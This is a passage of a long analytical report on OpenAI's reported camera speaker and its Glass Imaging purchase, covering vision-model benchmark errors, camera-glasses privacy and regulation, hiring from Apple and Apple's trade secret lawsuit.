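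Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but these errors probably come mostly from the models rather than the images. People can answer the test questions from the same pictures, so the necessary detail was there. When a model answers a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, it has received the same pixels both times. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text, as one would expect if the image encoder had already lost or confused the detail.

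The 73% figure is a poor guide to how often a home device would fail, because the test used only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong, and the share also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. The test pictures were clean, so the results don't show how many more mistakes a bad camera would cause.

A second benchmark supports the same conclusion. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models but scored only 65.6%, even though it needed just one correct answer in three tries. It scored 27.5% on counting questions. When asked how many rings in a picture matched a marked one, it answered 56, 78 and 121 on successive tries, while the correct number was 106.

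These scores overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed the questions that models found easy. The people could also zoom in, which gave them an advantage on small details. Still, some of the errors would cause problems for a home assistant. Four leading models said on every try that a fox in a picture was looking at the viewer, when it was looking left. A speaker that misjudged where people were looking could answer remarks meant for someone else.

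The same four models also misread the made-up word "cirto" in a speech bubble. They always gave the word the context suggested, "grito", which is Spanish for "shout". *Seeing is Believing* (2026) tests for this kind of error with clear pictures of things that contradict common sense. Each question has one answer that matches the picture and three that match what people would normally expect, and the wording gives no hint that anything is odd. Models had the most trouble overriding expectations in pictures about science and mathematics.

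This habit could make any detail that a neural ISP invents more harmful. A blurry letter gives the model some reason for doubt, but the ISP may remove that reason by turning it into a crisp wrong letter. A person with an allergy would be better off hearing that the label is unreadable than getting a wrong reading.

### Processing pictures for a machine

Most image signal processors (ISPs) make pictures for people to look at. Making a picture attractive doesn't help a model interpret it, and noise reduction may remove useful information, such as a faint pen stroke.

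Engineers can instead run the ISP's output through a recognition model and adjust the ISP's weights to reduce the model's errors. The resulting pictures may look grainy or oddly colored. *UniISP* (2026) describes a system that it presents as the first attempt to optimize for human and machine vision at the same time. Because existing vision models were trained on finished pictures, the system includes an adapter that converts features of the raw data into a form they can use.

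Xing and colleagues adapted the model by placing a small adjustable filter in front of its vision encoder and retuning the encoder's first layers for each picture. This involved less than 1% of the model's weights and raised scores on damaged pictures by up to 8.6%. Scores rose without a cleaner picture, which suggests that part of the problem is how well the encoder is matched to the picture.

OpenAI is in a good position to try this because it trains its own models and, if the reports are right, now owns an ISP that it can retrain too. Glass Imaging's method would need to be trained to reduce the model's wrong answers instead of to match a clean picture. The main difficulty is that an ISP tuned to one model might suit the next one less well, and OpenAI replaces its models far more often than people replace their speakers. If the ISP runs on a programmable chip, OpenAI could retune it through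 software updates.

On a phone, the owner also wants to look at the photos, so the ISP would have to produce a second version for viewing or compromise on a single one. A speaker without a screen mostly avoids this conflict. It could skip the color and tone adjustments that people care about and use its limited computing power to keep text legible.

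## How have buyers and bystanders received AI devices with cameras?

Buyers rejected Humane's AI Pin, but they have bought millions of Meta's camera glasses. Many bystanders dislike the glasses, and several European regulators share their concerns. OpenAI's planned speaker would mostly see family and guests rather than strangers in the street, but it could still meet similar objections, especially if it recognizes faces.

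### The Humane AI Pin

Humane, a startup Altman had invested in, launched the AI Pin in November 2023 for $699. SiliconANGLE's *HP to acquire assets from 'Ai Pin' maker Humane in $116M deal* (2025) describes a smartphone substitute that people wore like a brooch and controlled by voice. It had a camera but no screen, and a laser projected information such as the time onto the wearer's hand. The pin needed a subscription, which GZERO puts at $24 a month including mobile data, so the first year cost $987.

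The Humane AI Pin's assistant was slow and unreliable. In one test by The Verge, it took 13 seconds to respond and misidentified the Brooklyn Bridge, according to TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup*. A sharper camera would hardly have helped, because the bridge is so large. According to a review that Siegler quotes, the delays came from Humane's servers, which had to process almost every request, and the pin couldn't set a timer or read a calendar. Wong, in *Humane's Ai Pin Isn't Ready to Replace Your Phone*, could not get videos or full-resolution photos to upload during the first three days. Reviewers liked the live translation, but the pin often overheated.

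By August 2024, customers were returning Humane's AI pins faster than the company was selling them, The Verge reported. HP bought parts of Humane for $116 million in February 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*), about 14% of the $850 million at which investors had once valued the company. Owners had ten days to save their data before the pins lost every function except the battery display, according to The Decoder's *Humane ends its AI pin in ten days* (2025). OpenAI's speaker could become useless in the same way if OpenAI switched off the servers behind it.

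### Why Meta's glasses sold better

Meta makes its camera glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025. A year earlier, the company announced that sales had reached 2 million, according to UploadVR.

| | Humane AI Pin | Ray-Ban Meta glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $699 plus $24 a month | From $299 at launch in 2023, no subscription |
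| Phone | Meant to replace it | Works with it through an app |
| Battery | Inconsistent, with overheating | About 4 hours in the first version, 8 in the second |
| Use without AI | Calls, photos and music, often unreliable | Ordinary glasses, headphones and a camera |

The most important difference is probably that Meta's glasses still work as sunglasses, play music and take pictures for people who never speak to the assistant, whereas the pin had little to offer when its assistant failed. Price mattered too, but a low price isn't enough. The Rabbit r1, a handheld AI device with a camera, cost only $199 and had no subscription, yet reviewers saw little reason to carry it alongside a phone. Battery life doesn't explain the gap well, since the first Meta glasses lasted only about four hours. The glasses also benefited from a famous brand and EssilorLuxottica's thousands of shops.

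OpenAI's speaker would still play music and control appliances if its assistant disappointed people. But much cheaper speakers already do both, so the assistant would have to be worth most of the difference in price.

Sales of the Meta glasses have grown more slowly than earlier in the year, according to *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story on KSL. EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue was €486 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 20% at constant exchange rates, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). That figure includes Nuance Audio hearing products, so it isn't an exact measure of camera glasses sales.

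The research firm Omdia reported much faster growth for the first half of 2026, with 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide, up 127% from a year before. Meta shipped 3.4 million of them. These figures are hard to reconcile with EssilorLuxottica's. They imply that all companies together shipped only about 1.9 million pairs in the first half of 2025, so EssilorLuxottica would have had to sell more than 5 million in the second half to pass 7 million for the year. Meta's shipments would then have fallen by about a third or more in the first half of 2026. Christmas shopping could explain part of such a fall, but Omdia and EssilorLuxottica may also be counting differently.

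Demand is well below the most ambitious production plans. Bloomberg's *Meta Seeks Doubling of Ray-Ban AI-Glasses Output on Demand* (2026) reported in January that Meta had suggested building capacity for at least 20 million pairs a year.

### Cameras in the home, and new rivals

Amazon's Echo Look, a voice-controlled camera without a screen, cost $200 when it came out in 2017. It photographed its owner's outfits and gave fashion advice. Amazon discontinued it in 2020. It is the closest precedent for OpenAI's speaker, but only weak evidence of how well the speaker will do, because a phone could easily do the Echo Look's main job.

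Home devices that combine a camera with a screen have lasted longer. Amazon has sold several generations of its Echo Show displays, whose cameras let owners make video calls and check on the house while away. Google's Nest Hub Max, which cost $229 in 2019, could also recognize a member of the household and show that person's calendar, or pause music when someone raised a hand. Facebook's Portal was good at video calls too, but the company stopped making it for consumers in 2022. OpenAI's speaker couldn't show the other person in a video call, so its camera would have to be useful mainly for what the assistant could do with it.

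Several competitors are preparing products or already selling them. Apple unveiled a home display called HomeView in autumn 2026. The company could also add cameras to future AirPods, according to reports cited by ConsumerAffairs (2026). Reuters reported in October that Google would launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of the year. The Chinese companies Xiaomi, RayNeo and Rokid already sell camera glasses.

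### What bystanders object to

Many people who would wear camera glasses don't want others to record them with a pair. Bitkom's *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026) reports that 43% of respondents in a German survey said they would wear smart glasses, but 76% did not want to be recorded by someone else's. The two percentages add up to 119, so at least 19% of respondents held both views if everyone answered both questions. Bitkom represents the German digital industry, so it has little reason to exaggerate the objections.

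In the same survey, 62% said they would not let someone wearing smart glasses into their home. With OpenAI's speaker, the host would own the camera and the visitor would be in front of it. A visitor might find it awkward to ask a friend to switch the speaker off, and a cleaner or babysitter might not feel able to ask at all.

Covert filming is the most obvious harm. Jungle World describes a video, which later appeared on social media, of a man trying to pick up a woman who hadn't noticed that he was filming her. In 2025, a man tried to use his glasses to film a woman in a brothel in Auckland, New Zealand. Blätter reports that he was not convicted because the judges thought the consequences of a conviction would be out of proportion to the offense.

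Some schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues have banned Meta's AI glasses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). The optician chain Hans Anders stopped selling them in the Netherlands and Belgium. Norway's government plans to propose a temporary ban in places such as schools, beaches and health facilities.

Meta's main safeguard against covert filming is a small white light on the frame of its smart glasses. In a study by HateAid, a German group that campaigns against the glasses, 61% of adults did not recognize the light as a recording signal (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). German authorities disagree about whether the light is good enough. The federal network agency found it recognizable and saw no grounds for a ban (Nicolaus, 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*), but Hamburg's data protection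 commissioner reached the opposite conclusion.

Hamburg's investigators took a pair of the glasses apart, tested the light, and published their findings in a 53-page report (summarized in PPC Land, 2026). The light was essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and indoors it was visible only to people who were close and looking straight at it. On the second version of the glasses, it stayed dark when the wearer merely asked Meta's assistant about the surroundings. That finding is the most relevant to OpenAI, whose speaker would use its camera mainly to answer questions. Reports say that lights will show when the speaker is listening, but not whether they will also show when it is using its camera.

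**Face recognition.** The investigators also found database tables with names such as "face" and "face_group" in Meta's app. The tables were empty, and the investigators could not confirm that the glasses identified anyone. But WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had reported in June 2026 that users could trigger software that recognized people the glasses had seen before. Meta changed the software later that month, but removing the feature doesn't prevent all face recognition, because a wearer can send pictures to another service. In 2024, two Harvard students identified strangers by connecting Meta's glasses to a face search engine.

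A company's workers may also see footage of bystanders. The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported in early 2026 that contractors in Kenya who labeled footage from Meta's glasses had seen people undressing and using the toilet. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon's home-camera company Ring of giving staff far too much access to customers' videos, and said one employee had watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

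Meta trains AI on European users' conversations with its assistant unless they object. The wearer can opt out, but a passer-by has no practical way to object beforehand. The Hamburg report warns that personal data can become part of a model's weights, and that later users can sometimes extract it.

### What European law would require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using information about an identifiable person. It exempts purely personal or household activities. A family asking its speaker about a yogurt pot would probably be exempt, but OpenAI would not. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) explains that companies supplying the technology for household activities must still follow the GDPR. It gives the example of a provider that analyzes a picture containing other people to answer the user's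 question. The statement is not binding and concerns glasses, but its reasoning applies just as well to a speaker.

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš, whose security camera also filmed a public footpath. The same could apply to someone whose speaker has a camera and films a public space from a windowsill.

For an ordinary picture, OpenAI could try to rely on a "legitimate interest", which requires weighing its reasons for using the picture against the rights of the people in it. Using a picture to answer a question and then deleting it at once would be much easier to justify than keeping it for training. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a legitimate interest "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training on bystanders'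 images.

Face recognition is harder to justify. The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people, and the exception most likely to fit a home speaker is explicit consent. The owner can consent when setting up the speaker, but to find the owner in a room, the software has to measure everyone else's face too. In earlier guidelines, the EDPB considered a hotel that scans everyone at its entrance to spot important guests, and concluded that the hotel needed consent from everyone it scanned. A speaker could reduce the problem by looking for a face only after an enrolled person presses a button, although other people might still be in the picture.

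The EU may soon loosen its rules on training AI. In October 2026, member states agreed on a position, not yet law, that would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a basis for training AI and drop the unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. The Commission's original proposal would also have allowed people to confirm their identity with biometric data under their sole control, which would favor recognition on the device but do little for guests.

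Courts may act sooner. Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and stop the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is due by 24 December 2026. If the court bars the training, OpenAI would have good reason to keep European guests' pictures out of its own training data.

### What Illinois law would require

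The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the most important American law for a device that recognizes people, because individuals can sue under it without proving harm. It covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints, so a device that recognized people by voice instead would also be covered. Before collecting either, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The company must delete the data when it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

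The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If speakers in 10,000 Illinois households each unlawfully scanned the faces of ten different guests, damages at $1,000 per guest would total $100 million. The total could once have been far higher, because the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that every scan counted as a separate violation. The state amended the law in August 2024 so that a person can generally recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

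Device makers could realistically face large claims over face recognition. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that recognized faces in users' photos. But guests might find it harder to win than enrolled users would. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for Meta because the face data Meta had computed from photos of people without Facebook accounts could not identify them. A speaker's maker might have the same defense if the device measured a guest's face, found no match and discarded the result, but probably not if it stored data to recognize a regular visitor.

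In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court found that Apple did not possess or collect its customers' face and fingerprint data, because the data stayed on their devices and under their control. OpenAI could design its speaker the same way. It could also leave out face recognition in Illinois, as Amazon did when it added the feature to Ring cameras.

### How much the safeguards prevent

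A recording light can warn people but can't stop anyone from filming, so Meta made its glasses check whether the light is covered. The Hamburg investigators found that the glasses checked only at the start of a video, and that some stickers and paints fooled the sensor. An independent test in September found that an update had fixed the first weakness, according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*. It is less clear whether the update also defeats every sticker. *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益* (何, 2026) reported in October that Amazon's Indian site still carried stickers for blocking the light, some advertised for secretly recording business meetings.

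A physical shutter gives much stronger protection because, when closed, it blocks the lens even if a hacker controls the software. It also lets guests see that the camera is off. Several Echo Show models have one. The Nest Hub Max has an electronic switch instead, so visitors have to trust that it works. Neither helps much if the owner leaves the camera on all day, and a shutter doesn't turn off the microphones.

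If the speaker processed pictures itself and sent none to OpenAI, the company could not train on them and its staff could not look at them. The owner could still use the speaker to spy on a babysitter. OpenAI will probably process only some pictures on the device, since difficult questions are likely to need its cloud models. A company can also change how a device handles data after selling it, as Amazon did in March 2025 when it removed an option that had let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings from going to the cloud.

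Deleting a picture limits how long it can do harm, but only if every copy is removed. Hamburg's investigators found that deleting chats with Meta's assistant left the questions in a separate voice log. Deletion also comes too late if a company has already trained a model on the picture. A court can also suspend deletion. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order lasted several months.

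### What OpenAI has said about privacy

OpenAI does not appear to have published any privacy rules for its planned devices. Altman has argued that conversations with an AI should be legally protected in much the same way as conversations with a doctor or lawyer, but that would mainly protect the user. He has also promised a device that knows about its owner's whole life, which suggests it would collect more data, much of it about other people.

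OpenAI's existing rules for ChatGPT would not work well in a shared room. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use conversations and uploaded pictures for training unless the user turns this off. If the speaker worked the same way, its owner would decide for every guest, an arrangement much like the one the Hamburg regulator objected to in Meta's glasses. OpenAI could avoid this by leaving training off unless the owner turns it on, and by excluding any picture that shows someone who hasn't agreed.

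## How does the purchase continue OpenAI's hiring from Apple?

OpenAI has hired heavily from Apple for its hardware team, and Glass Imaging's two founders worked on iPhone cameras. But Tom Bishop left Apple in 2018 and Ziv Attar had left by 2019, so OpenAI was probably paying mostly for what they had built since leaving. Neither OpenAI nor the founders have confirmed that Bishop and Attar now work at OpenAI.

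### The founders' years at Apple

Attar started LinX Imaging, an Israeli maker of small phone cameras, in 2011. According to CXOTalk's *Ziv Attar, GLASS Imaging*, a flattering biography, LinX built the first portrait effect based on two cameras and the first phone camera to combine a black-and-white picture with a color one. Adding the black-and-white picture helps in dim light because a sensor without color filters catches more light. Apple bought LinX in 2015, and Attar then led the development of Portrait Mode, which launched with the iPhone 7 Plus.

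Bishop was already at Apple when Attar arrived. He worked there from 2013 to 2018 on the core technology of Portrait Mode, according to The Org's *Tom Bishop*. As an academic he had studied how to remove blur from pictures, raise their resolution and estimate depth, so GlassAI is close to that work. In RSIP Vision's *Computer Vision News* (2022), he recalled that the team "had to push hard" for a second camera when phones still had only one.

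Portrait Mode imitates a large camera, whose wide lens can keep a face sharp while the background melts into blur. A phone's tiny lens keeps nearly everything in focus, so software has to work out what is far away and blur it. With two cameras side by side, a nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and the size of the shift gives the distance:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

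Here $Z$ is the distance to the object, $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras and $d$ is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels and a gap of 1 centimeter, a face 1.5 meters away shifts by 20 pixels and a wall 3 meters away by 10. The software repeats this calculation across the picture to make a depth map, then blurs each area according to how much nearer or farther it is than the face.

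Small errors matter a lot in this calculation. If the software measures the wall's shift as 9 pixels instead of 10, it puts the wall at 3.3 meters. A tree 10 meters away shifts by only 3 pixels, so a one-pixel error puts it at 7.5 or 15 meters. The software therefore needs data on how each lens bends the picture and exactly how the two modules sit in the phone. Hair is especially hard because a single pixel may contain both a strand and the background. Bishop told RSIP Vision that a later attempt to bring the effect to video still had faults around the edges.

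Although Portrait Mode adds blur and GlassAI removes it, both depend on measuring and correcting for the flaws of small, mass-produced cameras. The experience could also help OpenAI directly, because a speaker with two cameras could use the same geometry to detect whether someone is holding a packet up to it or standing across the room.

Bishop founded Glass Imaging with Attar in 2019, and later said that designing the hardware and software together let them explore cameras that had not been possible before. A startup was a good place to try this because it had no existing phone to protect.

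### How many former Apple people work at OpenAI?

Tang Tan is the most senior of OpenAI's hires from Apple. He spent 24 years at Apple, ending as vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that he would leave in February 2024 to lead hardware engineering on Jony Ive's AI device project, which was then still at the hiring and concept stage. Tan co-founded io Products in 2024 and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer after OpenAI bought io. Evans Hankey, a former head of industrial design at Apple, also co-founded io.

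Hiring sped up after the io deal. In a November 2025 post, Gurman (2025) put the hardware group's recent intake at about 40 people in roughly a month, many of them from Apple. The largest figure comes from the complaint in Apple's lawsuit, in which Apple (2026) says that "over four hundred" of its former employees now work at OpenAI. These counts cover different groups:

| Period | Count | Who is included | Source |
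|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | Apple hardware staff who joined OpenAI | The Information, via MacRumors |
| January to September 2025 | More than two dozen | Apple hardware staff who joined OpenAI | The Information, via MacRumors |
| October to November 2025 | About 40 | New hardware staff, many from Apple | Gurman |
| July 2026 | More than 400 | Former Apple employees anywhere in OpenAI | Apple |
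| July 2026 | More than 400 | OpenAI's hardware group, whatever their previous employer | Forlini and Herrera |

Some coverage confuses the last two figures. The complaint doesn't break down the 400 former Apple employees by job, hiring date or how they came to OpenAI, so it doesn't support Fortune's (2026) description of them as people drawn by the chance to work on new devices. The total could include AI researchers, recruiters, people who came with io, people who left Apple long ago and worked elsewhere in between, and people who once had a summer job in an Apple Store.

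The earlier figures suggest that many of the 400 joined recently or work outside hardware. The first three rows of the table add up to about 75 people. Adding all of the roughly 55 who came with io, even though some had never worked at Apple, brings the total to about 130 and leaves about 270 unaccounted for. The hardware group roughly doubled between February and July 2026, so many of the 270 could have joined it then, but probably not all. Elsewhere in the complaint, Apple says only that the hardware division hired "scores" of Apple engineers in the months after the io deal.

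Apple has a reason to present the largest number it can, since a higher total makes its claim of a pattern more persuasive. The figure is still plausible, because both companies are large employers in the same region. It is unclear whether the figure includes Attar and Bishop, because nobody has said whether they had joined OpenAI when Apple filed the complaint on 10 July.

### Was camera engineering a gap?

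OpenAI had hired camera engineers from Apple before it bought Glass Imaging. The Decoder's *OpenAI taps Apple talent and suppliers for AI hardware push* lists cameras among the specialities it had recruited by September 2025, along with interface design, wearables, audio, manufacturing design and supply chain management. BGR's *Apple Loses More Top Talent, This Time To Jony Ive And OpenAI* cites a later report by Gurman that lists camera engineering first among the areas where Apple had lost people. Others came from chip design, device testing, and the teams behind the iPhone, Mac and Vision Pro, Apple's headset. A Wall Street Journal review of LinkedIn profiles also found people with robotics experience, according to MacRumors' *Apple Bleeding Talent to OpenAI* (2025).

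Two of OpenAI's senior hires from Apple worked on products that rely heavily on optics. *Apple rocked by executive departures* (Gurman, 2025) reported that OpenAI was hiring Cheng Chen, a senior director of display technologies whose work included the Vision Pro's optics. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Paul Meade, who had been in charge of the Vision Pro and Apple's smart glasses, according to *OpenAI poaches Apple Vision Pro and smart glasses chief* (Mendes, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

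None of the senior people named in these reports was mainly responsible for the iPhone's camera or its image processing. "Camera engineering" is a broad label that covers choosing a sensor, fitting the module into the body, testing it in the factory and tuning the pictures, and few people who do this work would know how to build a neural ISP. OpenAI has many researchers who can train neural networks, but most of them have probably never had to correct for a particular plastic lens. The most likely gap was therefore in people who could do both.

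### What buying a company adds

OpenAI could have tried to hire Attar and Bishop without buying their company. It attracts experienced engineers with stock grants that can exceed $1 million, according to a MacRumors report citing The Information. For the reported price of Glass Imaging, OpenAI could have given $1 million grants to 300 people. The purchase makes sense only if the company was worth much more to OpenAI than its employees alone.

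The purchase gives OpenAI an intact team that already knows how to take a camera module from the lab to a finished network. New recruits who were just as good would still need time to learn to work together. Bishop has described the team's knowledge as running from optics and sensors to algorithms and phone chips, a mix that is hard to assemble by hiring one person at a time.

An engineer who leaves Apple may take general skill and experience but not Apple's code. By buying Glass Imaging, OpenAI would get the company's trained networks, lens simulator and measuring lab, along with the right to use them. That right is a big advantage while Apple is suing over what its former staff brought with them. The purchase wouldn't protect OpenAI completely, because Apple's employment agreement forbids people to use its secrets "during or after employment". Attar and Bishop would still have to keep old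 Apple secrets, although much of what they knew about phone cameras in 2018 is probably out of date.

Glass Imaging's known patents mostly cover lenses and moving parts, so they would be more useful for designing a camera than for protecting GlassAI. OpenAI would not get Portrait Mode. Patents on work the founders did as Apple employees normally belong to Apple, and LinX's patents presumably went to Apple when it bought the company.

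Glass Imaging's **customer data** probably includes detailed measurements of its customers' cameras, perhaps some of them unreleased. These measurements could help OpenAI choose parts, but customers usually share such data under confidentiality agreements, and using it for a rival device could lead to another trade secret lawsuit.

A buyer can encourage founders to stay by holding back part of the price for some years, much as an employer can with a stock grant. In California, a buyer can also require owners who sell their shares not to compete with the business they sold, even though the state generally voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. OpenAI could therefore have asked Attar and Bishop not to start another camera software company, which it couldn't ask of an ordinary recruit. Nobody has disclosed whether it did.

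Terms that keep founders at an acquirer eventually expire. Attar sold LinX to Apple in 2015 and was running a new company by 2019. OpenAI might keep Glass Imaging's founders for about as long, which would be enough time for them to work on its first devices but perhaps not later ones.

Of OpenAI's other purchases, the most similar is Software Applications Incorporated, which made the Mac assistant Sky. Two of its founders, Ari Weinstein and Conrad Kramer, sold an earlier startup, Workflow, to Apple in 2017, and Apple turned their app into Shortcuts. They later left Apple, started Software Applications and sold it to OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI said that the whole Sky team would join and that it would build Sky's features into ChatGPT. Attar also sold a startup to Apple, left and started another that OpenAI bought.

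Other deals were more for the team or more for the product. When OpenAI bought Roi, a personal finance app, in 2025, only the chief executive joined and the app closed. Statsig's founder became a senior OpenAI executive, but OpenAI said that Statsig would keep serving its customers. The io purchase was mostly for the team, since io had no product on sale. The Glass Imaging deal is probably most like the Sky deal, because Glass Imaging's software already works and OpenAI would need the people who made it to adapt it to each new camera.

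### Apple's efforts to keep its staff

Apple can't do much to stop employees from leaving, so it has to persuade them to stay. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, though taking and using confidential documents would be a problem.

In August 2025, Apple abruptly canceled a meeting in China for its manufacturing and supply chain teams. MacRumors reported that executives worried about having so many people away from headquarters when the company needed to prevent more departures to OpenAI. By December, Apple had told its human resources staff to step up recruitment and retention, and Tim Cook, then chief executive, was offering key people better pay.

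In March 2026 Apple gave its iPhone product designers stock worth $200,000 to $400,000 each, according to MacRumors' *Apple Gives iPhone Designers Bonuses Up to $400K to Counter OpenAI Poaching* (2026). They receive the stock over four years, which adds $50,000 to $100,000 a year if the share price stays level. OpenAI's largest grants are at least two and a half times Apple's top award. Tan used to run the part of Apple that received the awards, so he presumably knows whom he would like to hire from it.

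Money is only part of the reason people leave Apple. Some staff told The Information that they were frustrated with bureaucracy and with making small changes to existing products. Bonuses do little to address either complaint. Many employees contacted OpenAI themselves because they wanted to work with Ive and Tan. Keeping staff was still a major challenge for John Ternus when Apple named him as Cook's successor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s New CEO Will Need to Stave Off Exodus of Top Talent* (2026).

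Apple has also lost staff to companies other than OpenAI. Gurman reported that the team responsible for the physical look of Apple's products had been "nearly wiped out" over about five years, but many of its members went to LoveFrom or other companies, some of them before OpenAI had a hardware business. Meta hired Apple's interface design chief, Alan Dye, and several leading AI researchers. OpenAI hired some of the hardware engineers working on Apple's tabletop robot, a loss that may hurt Apple more because the robot would compete with OpenAI's speaker in the home.

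These measures could not have kept Attar and Bishop, who left Apple before OpenAI was recruiting for devices. Buying Glass Imaging took no one from Apple's current staff, but it gave a competitor a company that Apple could have bought, as it had bought LinX.

At least one employee who joined OpenAI from Apple has since returned to Apple. The employee spent six months at OpenAI and left on 2 June 2026, according to court filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026). It is unclear from one case how often this happens, and this case is public only because OpenAI accuses the employee of taking confidential files, which Apple says it has been unable to find.

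## What does Apple's lawsuit mean for OpenAI's devices?

Apple's lawsuit could force OpenAI to change parts of its devices, but it probably won't stop a launch in 2027. Apple has not asked the court to ban any particular product, and the trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, possibly after the speaker goes on sale. Before the trial, the main risk is that the court orders OpenAI not to use specific Apple secrets, which would cause delays if OpenAI's designs or factories depend on them.

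### What Apple alleges

Apple filed its complaint, *Apple v. Liu*, in federal court in San Jose, California, on 10 July 2026. It is suing OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, OpenAI's commercial company, io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan is OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Liu is an electrical engineer who worked on the iPhone for more than eight years and joined OpenAI in January 2026.

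Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop when he left and discovered in February that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He told a colleague still at Apple that this was "so funny". Over several weeks, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards. Apple says he also advised the colleague on which secret projects to study before her own OpenAI interview, and on how to copy files without trouble from the security team. She joined OpenAI in April.

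The allegations against Tan are mostly about job interviews. Apple says he used its internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products, and told them to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell". In its instructions to candidates, OpenAI also asked for slides, design files and "prototypes". Interviewers requested parts including batteries, circuit boards and back glass in different colors. One candidate was surprised that people had brought parts, because he hadn't known they could take them out of the office.

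Apple also accuses OpenAI of getting secrets through suppliers. It says OpenAI or io had one of Apple's partners carry out a secret metal-finishing process, after misleading the partner into believing Apple had agreed. OpenAI allegedly approached a second supplier, which works on power and batteries, with questions that only an insider would know to ask.

The evidence against Liu looks strongest, because Apple has his messages and its own server logs. Apple quotes no messages or documents in its allegation about the metal finishing, the one most closely tied to a finished product. Apple admits it has "virtually no visibility" into what happened inside OpenAI, so its claim that OpenAI used the downloaded files in its designs is largely an inference.

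The complaint divides Apple's secrets into five categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hardware engineering and product design | Circuit designs, unreleased products, ways to stop wireless signals interfering |
| Manufacturing and industrial design | Custom machinery, metal alloys, metal finishes |
| Component technologies | Batteries, power chips, and display, sound and touch parts |
| Testing and development | Test data, failure analyses, approaches that Apple tried and rejected |
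| Supply chain and business operations | Supplier contracts, names of specialized suppliers, staff assignments |

### How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI denies the allegations and argues in court that Apple is trying to cast "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report.

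This defense is somewhat persuasive. Engineers normally discuss their past work in interviews, and a part from an iPhone already on sale is hardly secret, since anyone can buy the phone and take it apart. Apple doesn't identify a specific unreleased part that a candidate handed over. But Tan's alleged questions about unannounced products are harder to defend, because a candidate would almost certainly have to reveal something confidential to answer them.

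OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), a blog post from 3 August, defends Liu by publishing messages in which Apple employees asked for his help after he had left. On 5 March, for example, he directed former colleagues to a team folder and suggested whom to contact. Another person called this "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. OpenAI says former employees often keep access to Apple's files because Apple fails to revoke it.

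The messages could explain why Liu looked at some Apple files after leaving, but not the downloads that allegedly began around 9 February, since there are no published messages between 31 January and 14 February. They also don't cover the alleged interview coaching.

The two companies also disagree about a letter from February. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns and got no response. OpenAI replies that Apple's lawyers emailed the wrong person and said they were "resolving any issues". The emails that OpenAI published don't support this account well. Apple's outside lawyer sent the letter to its intended recipient, OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang. The lawyer's mistake was in a second email, where he thanked Chang for a phone call he had actually had with a former Apple employee named Wang. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*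 (2026) calls this mistake irrelevant, because the original letter reached the right person.

Chang did write to Apple's in-house lawyers that evening, but only to ask whether the outside lawyer really represented them. They confirmed that he did, and the published emails contain no reply to the letter itself. The phrase "resolving any issues" described Wang's offer to cooperate, not an end to Apple's dispute with OpenAI. However, OpenAI may be right that Apple didn't raise the lawsuit's specific allegations at that stage.

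### What the law requires

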